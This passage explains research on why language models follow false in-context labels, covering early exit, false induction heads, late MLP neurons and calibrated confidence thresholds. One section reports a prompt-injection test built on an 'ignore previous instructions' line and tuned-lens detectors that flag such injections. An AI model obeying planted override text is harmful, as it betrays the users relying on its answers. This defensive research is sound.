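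Some of the benefit of early exit may also be unrelated to false labels. Halawi and colleagues were surprised to find that exiting at the critical layer improved accuracy on a majority of datasets even when the demonstrations were correct. They suggest that this reflects a mismatch between the pretraining objective and these classification tasks. With correct labels, early exit changes the average accuracies above by between −1.5 and +0.5 points, so any average loss is small.

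### Who picked the exit layer?

The exit layer differs from model to model, and the choice affects the results. The table below gives the layer Halawi and colleagues used for each model in their dataset-by-dataset comparison, and the number of datasets on which exiting at that layer beat the full model under permuted labels. The total of sixteen datasets includes the toy task and a variant of the film reviews with the labels "A" and "B".

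| Model | Layers in the model | Exit after layer | Datasets won, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 48 | 36 | 13 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | 27 | 14 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 14 | 11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 13 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 5 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-tuned | 48 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 28 | 17 | 13 |
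| GPT-NeoX, instruction-tuned | 44 | 32 | 11 |

The paper gives no rule for choosing these layers and describes no separate set of prompts for choosing them. They were most likely chosen from the same curves that supply the scores in the table. Picking the best of several dozen layers this way tends to select one that did well partly by chance, so its score will be somewhat too high. A bias of a point or so would hardly matter for GPT-J, but it could account for the whole average gain in GPT-NeoX.

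Two of the models have different exit layers in different parts of the paper. GPT2-XL exits after layer 30 for the averages and layer 36 for the dataset counts, while GPT-NeoX exits after layer 32 for the averages and layer 27 for the counts. Instruction tuning moved the exit for GPT2-XL from layer 36 to layer 7. This suggests either that the useful layer changes a lot with further training or that many layers score about the same, so the choice among them is nearly arbitrary.

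Eleven wins out of sixteen, the result for four of the models, is also weak evidence. If each dataset were a coin flip, eleven or more wins would occur about one time in ten, even without any selection of the layer. Fifteen or sixteen wins would be very unlikely by chance. So the evidence is strong for GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, good for the base GPT-NeoX (though its average gain is tiny) and weak for most of the Pythia models.

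The models may also have seen the datasets in training. Wynn and colleagues concluded that their models had memorised existing datasets, so they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones in later tests on Llama 3. If a middle layer is partly recalling a review's published label, its resistance to false demonstrations is weak evidence of how it would handle reviews the model has never seen.

### Error or relabelling

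One objection to scoring answers by the ordinary meanings of the labels is that the examples may have redefined them. If a prompt labels twenty favourable reviews "Negative", that is good evidence that "Negative" means favourable in that prompt. On this reading, the final layer has learned the rule in the examples, and exiting early merely returns an answer from before the rule took effect.

Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model simply learns a relabelling by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" in the film reviews with "A" and "B". If it does, the choice of label words shouldn't matter, and the layer-by-layer curves should look the same. The curves differed. Accuracy declined in the late layers in both versions, but an early exit did better than chance only with the real label words. The researchers conclude that the truth of the demonstrations matters to their results.

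The control is less decisive than that, because the model can learn what "A" means only from the demonstrations. In the "incorrect" version, the demonstrations pair favourable reviews with "B", but "A" is scored as the right answer, so no layer could beat guessing except by luck. The control does show that the middle layer's advantage depends on the ordinary meanings of the label words. The late decline with "A" and "B" reflects relabelling, since the model learned the only rule available and its answers were scored as wrong.

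In a more informative check, Halawi and colleagues also ran the film reviews in fifteen prompt formats with different wording. In ten of them, all of which ask for "positive" or "negative" or for "good" or "bad", accuracy under false labels rose and then fell across the layers. The four formats without this pattern use "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or a score of 0 or 5. (The fifteenth, with "liked" and "hated", had low accuracy even with correct labels.) Unlike the task with "A" and "B", a prompt that ends "Positive Review?" has a right answer regardless of the demonstrations, yet it produced no middle-layer peak for early exit to exploit. The middle layers may associate a hostile review with words like "bad" well before the model arrives at the answer "No". If so, early exit is useful mainly when the label naturally describes the input.

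Whether a model learns the flipped labels seems to depend on its size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in two-class demonstrations, with 16 per class, and scored the answers by the labels' ordinary meanings. A model that ignored the flip would keep its accuracy, one that guessed would drop to 50%, and one that learned the new rule would fall well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly adopted the new rule. None of the GPT-3 models, including the largest with 175 billion parameters, fell below chance. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance.

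The models in *Overthinking the Truth* are small by this standard, and GPT-J's average under permuted labels is at the level of guessing. GPT-J did not consistently follow either the ordinary meanings of the labels or the swapped ones. The relabelling objection is therefore weaker against these experiments than it would be if they were repeated with a very large model, whose final answers might follow the swapped rule almost perfectly.

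More recent results on small models mostly agree. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight inverted demonstrations. Every film-review prompt began with an instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG, which makes it less natural to read the inverted labels as deliberate. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on the SST-2 film reviews with correct demonstrations and 47.4% with inverted ones. On AG News, which has four topics, it gave the right label 43.9% of the time and the inverted label 20.8%. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong labels, it would have given the inverted one about 19% of the time, so it hardly copied the inverted pattern.

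Krishna Kumar puts most weight on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate would be zero whatever the model answered. It counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted one, and inversion gives every class a different label. The accuracy figures are the real evidence, and they suggest that the inverted labels confuse the model more than they teach it a new rule.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even when the prompt held as many examples as would fit. Other results support the relabelling view. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored models against the flipped labels and found that all of them learned the flipped task from the examples, including two with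 just over a billion parameters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model eventually adopted flipped labels for financial news, but needed substantially more examples than it did to take on a persona. Small models can apparently learn swapped labels on some tasks, but the ordinary meanings of the words slow them down.

The results with random labels are the best evidence against the objection, because those prompts contain no consistent rule to learn. GPT-J still lost 15 points on them, and early exit still beat the full model. Liu went further and labelled the dog and cat descriptions with five nonsense words in no particular order. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". They had learned which words were used as labels, although those words were useless for telling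 the animals apart. Some of the damage in late layers therefore comes from plain imitation. With permuted labels, imitation and relabelling are mixed, and accuracy alone can't separate them.

The distinction determines whether a practical system should use early exit. If a company uses "Positive" for a positive test result, which is bad news for the patient, and provides examples to make this clear, then exiting before the model has taken those examples into account would bring back the misunderstanding they were meant to prevent.

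### Instructions planted in the prompt

Besides false demonstrations, a model can be misled by a prompt injection, which is text that tells it to disregard its instructions and do something else. Halawi and colleagues ran a preliminary test on GPT-NeoX in which a planted line told the model to ignore previous instructions and output "NONE". On eight tasks, exiting at layer 20 did better than running the whole model, and sometimes better than asking the question with no demonstrations. For false labels, they had stopped the same model after layer 27 or 32. A system with one fixed exit might therefore stop too late for one kind of misleading content or too early for another.

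Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to continue both lines of work, first repeating the false-demonstration experiment on BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models. On SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible answers, accuracy under false labels peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer, modestly above the 33% expected from guessing. It fell to the level of guessing by the final layer. For most of the other models and tasks, some earlier layer was also more accurate than the final one.

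They then tested whether the sequence of predictions across layers could reveal an injection. They gave Pythia-12B nine question-answering and classification tasks, with and without a planted message telling it to print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log probability of every answer option at every layer and joined these numbers into one list. They fitted standard outlier detectors to the lists from normal prompts only and checked whether the detectors flagged the injected ones.

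The metric was AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The table gives results for six of the tasks with local outlier factor, one of the two detectors. The last column is a baseline that measures only how far the vector at the middle layer lies from those of normal prompts, without decoding any answers.

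| Task | Accuracy, normal to injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance at the middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% to 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% to 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% to 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% to 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% to 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 95.5% to 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

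The tuned lens detected injections almost perfectly on five of the nine tasks. It did much worse on the science questions in ARC and SciQ, where the attack was only partly successful. The simple distance measure matched or beat it on every task except ARC-Challenge. So injected prompts are clearly detectable in the middle layers, even without decoding any intermediate answers.

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) repeated the detection test on larger and newer models, up to Llama-3.3-70B, using a kind of trained lens that takes less compute. On the five tasks where the original test had been nearly perfect, the average AUROC was 0.997 at every model size they tried. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the trained lens reached only 0.80 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 on SciQ, but the logit lens did worse, at 0.68 and 0.56.

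These detectors flag a suspicious prompt but don't determine how to handle it. An unusual sequence of predictions doesn't imply that the right answer ranked first at some middle layer, and neither detection study took its answers from an early exit. Detecting a problem in part of a model also may not mean that intervening there will help. When Pettyjohn and colleagues studied a different problem, toxic language, in an eight-billion-parameter model, intervening tended to help least in the kinds of component where their lens detected the most toxicity (rank correlation −0.43).

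## Which components bring in the false label

Late attention heads are a likely source of the error, since only heads can bring the swapped labels to the final "Answer:", but late MLPs might cause most of the accuracy loss by amplifying what the heads bring in. To separate the two effects, Halawi and colleagues set only the late heads to zero, then only the late MLPs, then both. The table gives average calibrated accuracy over their fourteen datasets.

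| Model and last intact layer | Demonstration labels | Full model | Late heads zeroed | Late MLPs zeroed | Late layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, layer 16 | Permuted | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-J, layer 16 | Correct | 65.5% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL, layer 30 | Permuted | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT2-XL, layer 30 | Correct | 54.2% | 54.1% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
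| GPT-NeoX, layer 32 | Permuted | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX, layer 32 | Correct | 61.7% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.2% |

In GPT-J, switching off the late MLPs recovers only about half a point, while switching off the late heads recovers ten. So the late MLPs do little harm without input from the late heads. GPT2-XL shows the same pattern, but its standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the differences between its columns are hard to trust. In GPT-NeoX, zeroing the late heads doesn't help at all, and early exit barely helped either. The evidence that late attention brings in the false label therefore comes mainly from GPT-J.

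### How a label reaches the answer

Elhage and colleagues had earlier described a pair of heads that together continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "onion soup" and later "onion" again. At "soup", one head records that the previous word was "onion". At the later "onion", a second head, called an induction head, uses that record to find "soup" and raises the probability that "soup" comes next.

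Demonstrations rarely repeat the new input word for word, so a model that copies labels has to match reviews by meaning. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) proposes three steps for this, measured mostly in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B. Over roughly the first 28 layers, the token just before each label (the colon in "Answer:") accumulates a representation of the review. Attention heads then copy that representation onto the label token, so the position of a swapped "Positive" holds both the word and the features of a hostile review. Finally, heads at the last colon attend to label positions whose review resembles the new one and copy information from them into the residual stream at that colon.

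The model copies information about a review onto its label token almost identically whether the label is right or wrong. When Cho and colleagues replaced the labels with wrong ones, they counted nearly the same number of heads doing this copying at each depth. A simple classifier could read the review's features from the label position more easily when the label was right, but a wrong label still becomes available for copying, much as a correct one does. The order of the steps also helps explain the late split between true and false demonstrations, since a head cannot match reviews by meaning until earlier layers have represented that meaning and moved it to the labels.

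### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues looked for the heads that do the final copying. They define a false induction head by three properties. It concentrates its attention on the labels of earlier demonstrations (label-attending), it attends more to labels that follow inputs of the same true class as the new one (class-sensitive), and it raises the probability of the labels it attends to (label-promoting). In their toy task, the demonstrations label vegetables as "sport". When the new word is "beet", one such head attends to the "sport" labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

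The prefix-matching score combines the label-attending and class-sensitive properties. Let $\alpha_h(y_i)$ be the attention that head $h$ pays, from the new input, to the label of demonstration $i$. Let $c_i$ be that demonstration's true class, $c$ the true class of the new input and $k$ the number of labels. Then

$$\mathrm{PM}_h = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} \alpha_h(y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} \alpha_h(y_i)$$

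Suppose there are three labels, and a head puts 0.6 of its attention on labels after same-class inputs, 0.2 on the other labels and 0.2 elsewhere in the prompt. Its score is $0.6 - 0.2/2 = 0.5$. If each class has the same number of demonstrations, a head that spreads 0.8 of its attention evenly over all the labels puts about 0.27 on the same class and 0.53 on the other two. Its score is $0.27 - 0.53/2$, which is zero apart from rounding. The formula divides by $k-1$ so that heads like this one, which attend to labels regardless of class, score zero.

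On the toy task, scores stayed low in the early layers of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX and rose around the depth where accuracy under true and false labels diverges. To test for causation, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. Across the fourteen datasets, this reduced the gap between correct and permuted prompts by an average of 38.9% and lowered accuracy on correct prompts by an average of 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap and sometimes widened it. The researchers chose the heads using only the toy task, so the effect of removing them on film reviews and news topics is good evidence that the same few heads copy labels across tasks.

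The researchers also measured how strongly each head promotes the permuted label. They passed each head's output through the final normalisation and output matrix, as the logit lens does for a whole layer, and subtracted the boost to the correct label from the boost to the permuted one. The five heads averaged 6.5, while a hundred random sets of five averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The difference is very large, but 6.5 isn't the amount by which a head shifts the model's final logits. Normalising one head's output by itself rescales it, and in the real computation that output is a small part of a much larger sum.

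The 38.9% also needs some care because it is an average of fourteen percentages, and on some datasets the gap was so small that a few prompts could change the percentage greatly. On MRPC with random labels, removing the five heads closed 116% of the gap and removing five random heads closed 47%. Both figures are consistent with an original gap of only about 2 points. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, removing the five heads closed 29% of the gap under permuted labels, but accuracy on correct prompts fell by 6 points, and part of the narrowing came from that drop. AG News is a clearer success, since 32% of the gap closed and accuracy on correct prompts rose by 2.4 points.

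Removing the five heads also helped with the milder kinds of false prompt, but less. It narrowed the gap by an average of 31% with random labels and 15% when half of the labels were correct, whereas removing random heads widened the gap in both cases.

Removing the five heads leaves most of the gap. On the toy task, removing 15, 35 and then 75 heads brought further gains, so some of the copying evidently happens in lower-ranked heads. Halawi and colleagues caution that zeroing a head whose output is normally far from zero gives later layers an input unlike those in training, which can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to copying. They suggest substituting the head's average output instead, which would remove prompt-specific information while keeping the head's typical contribution.

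A head that finds similar reviews and copies their labels would be useful if the labels were right, so "false" describes the prompt more than the head. Removing the head does little harm on film reviews because the model can mostly judge a review without copying. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a study of off-by-one addition, suggests that such heads may do more than copy. In its task, the model must infer from examples that every sum is one too high, and the heads the study identifies carry that "+1" to the new sum. The model could similarly infer and apply a permutation of labels as a small function. The study also identifies two other groups of heads that help handle false demonstrations, so a search for label-copying heads alone would miss some of those involved.

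### When the examples are the only source of the rule

Film reviews suit early exit because the model can classify them without demonstrations. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses tasks where it can't. In one, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times. The prompt might give "8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8", "7 ? 2 = 5" and "9 ? 4 = 13", then ask for "6 ? 3". Three examples show addition, and the corrupted one shows subtraction. In the other task, invented words stand for colours and objects. Without examples, two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models answered 32% to 42% of the arithmetic questions correctly, about what guessing among three operators would give. They got 3% to 8% of the invented words right.

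A single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the other seven of eight examples were right. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer matched the corrupted operator 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing at random between the two wrong operators would match the corrupted one half the time, so the bad example influenced the models considerably, but less than the raw percentages suggest.

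Jiao and colleagues then trained linear probes to detect whether a given operator occurs anywhere in the demonstrations. The probes detected both the majority operator and the corrupted one in the early-to-middle layers. This establishes that information about the bad example is present early, but not that the model already favors the corrupted operator at that depth. They also used the logit lens, this time asking the model to name the operation so that the answer would be a word like "plus". Neither operator's name had appreciable probability until the late layers. In one set of readings, the correct and corrupted operators first appeared with nearly equal probabilities, 0.026 and 0.025, and reached 0.393 and 0.221 at the last layer shown.

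In these readings, the right operator's lead grew with depth, so exiting early would have given a less reliable choice or none at all. The logit lens may be missing an answer that it can't yet decode, but the models' weights also don't store a meaning for "?". The models have to infer it from the same examples that contain the error, and they need enough layers to read and compare those examples.

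The study attributes the errors to two groups of heads at different depths. "Vulnerability heads" pay a lot of attention to one demonstration and change their output a lot when that demonstration is corrupted. If $o$ is a head's output at the end of the prompt, its sensitivity is

$$S = \frac{\lVert o_{\text{corrupt}} - o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vulnerability score is $S$ multiplied by the average attention the head pays to the demonstration's tokens. "Susceptible heads" are those whose direct support for the right operator over the corrupted one falls most when the bad example is present, and they cluster in the late layers. They resemble false induction heads in their effect on the output, although the definition doesn't require them to attend to labels.

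The vulnerability heads are loosely described as "early to middle": in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, they appear at most depths before layer 30. More importantly for early exit, the vulnerability heads and the late susceptible heads seem to work in sequence. Masking the vulnerability heads reduced the late heads' susceptibility significantly more than masking random heads did. A model that exits before the late heads would therefore still carry the effects of the vulnerability heads.

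Masking either group of heads raised accuracy under corruption. The largest relative gain was 11%, from masking eight vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B, but masking only five of them had no effect. Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%. Masking random heads always lowered accuracy, by 0.4% to 5%, so the identified heads do matter, even where masking them helps little. In Qwen3-4B, ten of the twenty most susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, but only four of the twenty most vulnerable ones were. Late heads that follow a bad example may therefore be fairly general, as the five heads in GPT-J seem to be, while the damage in early layers depends more on the task.

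### False rules and late MLP neurons

Demonstrations can also teach a false rule about something the model has already learned. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,500 such prompts, built from 700 invented or pseudoscientific theories. In one prompt, the user proposes that the average net force on an object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time, and gives three worked examples that use this formula. The prompt then asks for the actual net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 8 newtons, because force depends on the change in velocity, but the user's formula gives 24.

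The main measure is the Reality Rate, the share of real answers among those that match either the real answer or the false rule:

$$\text{Reality Rate} = \frac{N_{\text{real}}}{N_{\text{real}} + N_{\text{context}}}$$

The Qwen3 base models scored about 24% to 28%. Removing the demonstrations raised the rate by 30 points on average, and removing both the demonstrations and the user's statement raised it by 44, so in most of these cases the models could have given the real answer. Newer commercial and open models ranged from 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

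Increasing model size didn't seem to improve resistance in the Qwen3 models, even though the largest did far better than the smallest on an ordinary test of learning from examples (72% against 45%). Li and colleagues describe resistance as declining with size, because the rate fell from 27.6% in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 24.1% in the largest, with 14 billion. But the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models scored 27.7% and 27.5%, so almost the entire drop comes from the largest model. Further training had larger effects. Symbol tuning, which replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary ones to make a model rely on its examples, cut the 14-billion-parameter model's rate to 8.3%. The researchers' own method, which mixes in training prompts whose demonstrated rule doesn't apply to the question, raised the rate to 36.9%.

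For the mechanism, they compared prompts with and without the demonstrations in Qwen3-4B Base and searched the MLPs for neurons that the demonstrations activate and that push the output towards the false answer. The strongest candidates were in layers 33 to 35, the last three of the model's 36 (counting from zero). On prompts held back from the search, they then replaced these neurons' activations with the values from the prompt without demonstrations:

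| Neurons replaced | Shift towards the real answer, in logits |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | +0.024 |
| Top 20 | +0.047 |
| Top 50 | +0.069 |

Random neurons from the same layers produced shifts close to zero. But the largest shift changes the odds between the two answers by only about 7%, and the result for twenty neurons is little more than one standard error (0.035) from zero. The neurons found are in late layers partly because the search covered only layers 24 to 35 and favoured neurons that act directly on the output. Li and colleagues accept that earlier layers may be involved. Attention heads, which they didn't test here, may be involved too.

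The finding is therefore compatible with the one in GPT-J, where zeroing the late MLPs made almost no difference. In both models, the MLPs could be passing on what heads have copied, with modest amplification. MLPs might also have a larger role in the formula task, because getting 24 from a formula requires a calculation that no demonstration contains, while copying "Positive" from an earlier review takes one attention step.

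### The same label every time

Some of the evidence most favourable to early exit comes from Liu's prompts that label every demonstration "cat" when the right answer is "dog". Llama-3.2-1B's score falls from about 100% in layers 9 to 11 to 0% by layer 14, but this drop is open to doubt because the score covers only "dog" items.

Liu scored only one class because a model trivially gets every cat right when all the demonstrations say "cat", so averaging over both classes would hide the collapse. He also reversed the labels, testing on cats after demonstrations that all said "dog", and found nearly the same collapse in the final answers of four Pythia models. A quirk of the word "cat" therefore can't explain the collapse in the final answers. The reversed test doesn't show what label decoding from layers 9 to 11 of Llama would produce for a cat, so the doubt about the 100% remains.

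Accuracy also fell to 49% on the comparison prompts, which had balanced, correct demonstrations, so only about half of the late decline can be attributed to the misleading labels. The two conditions had begun to diverge at layer 3, well before their accuracy curves separated, so some influence of the repeated label was present in the residual stream from early on.

The better evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces part of the internal state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Liu ran the 16-layer Pythia-1B on an all-"cat" prompt and swapped in attention outputs from a run on the same question with balanced demonstrations. Swapping them at layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the balanced prompt. Liu then tried all 560 possible sets of three layers. The average set recovered 18% of the difference between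 the two prompts, and each of the ten best sets included layer 7. Patching the MLPs had very little effect, which agrees with the GPT-J result. In Llama-3.2-1B the effect was more spread out, and recovering 89% of the difference took patching five layers (7, 9, 10, 14 and 15).

In Pythia-1B, patching just four heads in layers 7, 8 and 10 recovered 88%. But when Liu zeroed the heads that contributed most directly to the answer "cat", the probability of "dog" stayed near zero and accuracy on balanced prompts got worse. The two results can be reconciled because patching both removes a bad signal and writes in a good one from the balanced run, which a few heads may be enough to carry. Zeroing only removes a signal, so if many other heads also read the label "cat", they can keep supplying it. Liu suggests that such redundant pathways compensate for the loss.

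Redundancy may also explain why removing heads worked in GPT-J and failed here. With permuted labels, a head has to match the new review to earlier reviews of the same class to pick up the consistently wrong label, and few heads do this strongly. When all eight labels are "cat", any head that attends to any label will promote "cat". A head that attends to labels regardless of class would have a prefix-matching score of about zero in a balanced test, so a search based on that score would miss it.

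Liu argues that false induction heads can't account for his results, because the models still imitated prompts with assorted nonsense labels, which offered no single false label to copy. This is a strong argument against heads that copy one particular label, but a weaker one against copying in general, since heads that attend to all the labels and promote each a little would produce this kind of spread across labels. Either way, a head apparently doesn't need to be class-sensitive to do harm.

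The position of a demonstration also matters. One correctly labelled demonstration immediately before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100% against seven labelled "cat", but the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. For a user who has one trustworthy example, putting it just before the question may be simpler than changing how many layers run.

### What each account predicts for early exit

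Early exit should help most when late layers copy the false label from the context, and GPT-J on film reviews fits this case reasonably well. This explanation also predicts that early exit should help little where switching off the late heads doesn't help, and the GPT-NeoX results support this.

It also suggests switching off only the late attention heads and letting the MLPs run, a less drastic intervention that worked as well as an early exit in GPT-J. Removing only the five false induction heads is even more selective, but the failure in Pythia-1B suggests that it won't work when many heads carry the same label. All three interventions also remove useful copying.

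When the false label takes effect early, there are fewer layers where an exit could avoid it. In Pythia-1B, the repeated label's influence passes largely through layer 7 of 16, so an exit would have to come in the first half of the model, where the right answer may not be readable yet. When the rule exists only in the examples, as with the unknown operator, an exit should do no better than guessing until the late layers, and by then the corrupted rule is competing with the right one. Removing the examples wouldn't help either, because the models scored at about chance without them.

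For false rules about known facts, exiting Qwen3-4B just before layer 33 would probably help only a little. It would skip the late neurons, but replacing fifty of them changed the answer by less than 0.07 logits. An earlier exit might avoid more of the false rule's influence, but it might equally return an answer before the model has computed that the force is 8 newtons. Li and colleagues didn't decode answers from intermediate layers, so it isn't yet known whether "8" ever scores higher than "24" in those layers.

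## Choosing when to stop, and what can be guaranteed

Researchers knew that exiting GPT-J after layer 16 helped because they had measured every layer on prompts they had falsified. A deployed system can't detect whether a new prompt's context is false. Wynn and colleagues' method, released in October 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lets the exit layer vary with the prompt. The model exits once its confidence reaches a threshold, and a statistical test on example prompts sets that threshold.

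### Exit when confident, otherwise drop the context

Take a question $x$ with context $c$, and let $p_\ell(k \mid x, c)$ be the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to label $k$ when the readout considers only the task's labels. The layer's confidence is the probability of its top label:

$$q_\ell = \max_k \; p_\ell(k \mid x, c)$$

The system runs the layers in order and returns the top label of the first layer at which $q_\ell$ reaches the exit threshold $\lambda$. If no layer reaches $\lambda$, including the last, the system runs the model again on the question alone and returns the zero-shot answer.

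Suppose that, in the film-review task with swapped labels, layer 16 gives "Negative" a probability of 0.80. Later heads then copy the swapped label, and by layer 24 "Positive" has a probability of 0.92, the highest confidence of any layer. With these invented numbers, and a model that can classify the review unaided, the result depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | What the system does | Answer |
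|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Exits at layer 16 | Negative (right) |
| 0.90 | Exits at layer 24 | Positive (wrong) |
| 0.95 | Falls back to zero-shot | Negative (right) |

A stricter threshold is therefore not always safer, because the model can skip a correct early answer and continue until it is confident in the copied label. Wynn and colleagues found that average error often rose and fell as they raised the threshold, across many of their models and datasets.

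Confidence is also a poor guide in the first layers. In tests on 32-layer Llama models, early layers were often confident in wrong answers, and when exits could happen at any layer, no threshold both triggered early exits and preserved accuracy. Exits were therefore allowed only from layer 16 onwards. With two labels, the top one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the model always exits at layer 16 if the threshold is below 0.5.

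Wynn and colleagues describe the halfway point as an empirical choice that may not suit other applications. Someone must still choose a layer in advance, though only as the earliest one at which the model can exit. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy under true and false demonstrations diverged between layers 13 and 17, so on some tasks the false labels may already affect the earliest layer allowed.

The choice of confidence measure mattered less. The gap between the top two labels, or entropy, worked about as well as the top probability. But correcting for the model's preferred label was necessary, because without it accuracy and confidence were unstable from layer to layer.

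### Comparing exits with the zero-shot answer

Earlier confidence-based methods for language models used the final layer's output as the standard for early exits. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) introduced CALM, which lets a model exit at a different layer for each token. They tested it on an eight-layer version of Google's T5. The user sets a tolerance, and a calibration step searches for the lowest confidence threshold at which text generated with early exits differs from the full model's text by no more than that tolerance on average. If no threshold meets the tolerance, the system runs all the layers.

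With a tolerance of 0.05 for lost quality, CALM let T5 write news summaries using an average of 1.73 of its eight decoder layers per token, at an estimated 3.5 times the speed. To fill the gaps that early exits leave in the key-value cache, Schuster and colleagues copy the exit layer's vector to each skipped layer, which computes its keys and values from that copy. This lowered the quality of the summaries only slightly. When they made the model exit at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's, the summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with reference summaries, against 38.32 for the full model.

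*Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) also relies on the final layer, but adjusts the threshold while the system is in use. The method records how confident a shallow layer was in each token and whether the final layer chose the same token. It uses these records to estimate the lowest confidence at which the two layers are likely enough to agree.

When demonstrations are false, agreement with the final layer is the wrong target for the same reason as AdaDecode's check. Schuster and colleagues also offer a criterion that compares both outputs with a reference answer. It doesn't penalise an exit that is correct where the final layer is wrong, but it doesn't reward the improvement either. An exit that returns the copied label also incurs no loss, because the full model makes the same mistake.

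Wynn and colleagues compare the system with the same model's zero-shot answer instead. If $y$ is the right label, $\bar y_\lambda(x,c)$ the system's answer and $\hat y(x)$ the zero-shot answer, the loss is

$$d_\lambda = \mathbf{1}[\bar y_\lambda(x,c) \neq y] - \mathbf{1}[\hat y(x) \neq y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is +1 when the context turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 when the two answers are both right or both wrong.

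The risk $R(\lambda)$ is the average of this loss over the distribution of test cases, following the definition in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Here it equals the zero-shot accuracy minus the system's accuracy. The user sets a tolerance $\epsilon$, and the method looks for a threshold with $R(\lambda) \le \epsilon$. A tolerance of 0.05 allows the system to be up to five percentage points less accurate than the model with no context.

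### Testing the thresholds

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to test several on labelled prompts and keep the lowest one whose average loss is within the tolerance. But a small sample can make a bad threshold look good, and trying more thresholds makes this more likely. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems by treating each threshold as unsafe until the data provide enough evidence that it is safe.

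For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the risk exceeds $\epsilon$. A p-value measures how surprising the calibration results would be if that were true. For $n$ losses between 0 and 1, with an average $\hat R$ below $\epsilon$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid p-value:

$$p = e^{-2n(\epsilon - \hat R)^2}$$

With $N$ thresholds and a total error rate of 10%, the Bonferroni correction accepts each threshold whose p-value is at most $0.1/N$. Fixed-sequence testing takes the thresholds in an order set beforehand, compares each p-value with the full 0.1, and stops at the first failure. With either procedure, there is at least a 90% chance, over the random draw of the calibration data, that every accepted threshold has a risk of at most $\epsilon$. The designer can then choose any accepted threshold, such as the fastest or the most accurate.

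Fixed-sequence testing suits CALM, where stricter thresholds generally bring the output closer to the full model's, but it suits misleading context less well. If most prompts behaved like the film example, a search starting from the strictest threshold would accept the settings that fall back to zero-shot, then stop when 0.90 failed, without testing 0.75. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a version that starts at several points in the sequence and divides the permitted error among them.

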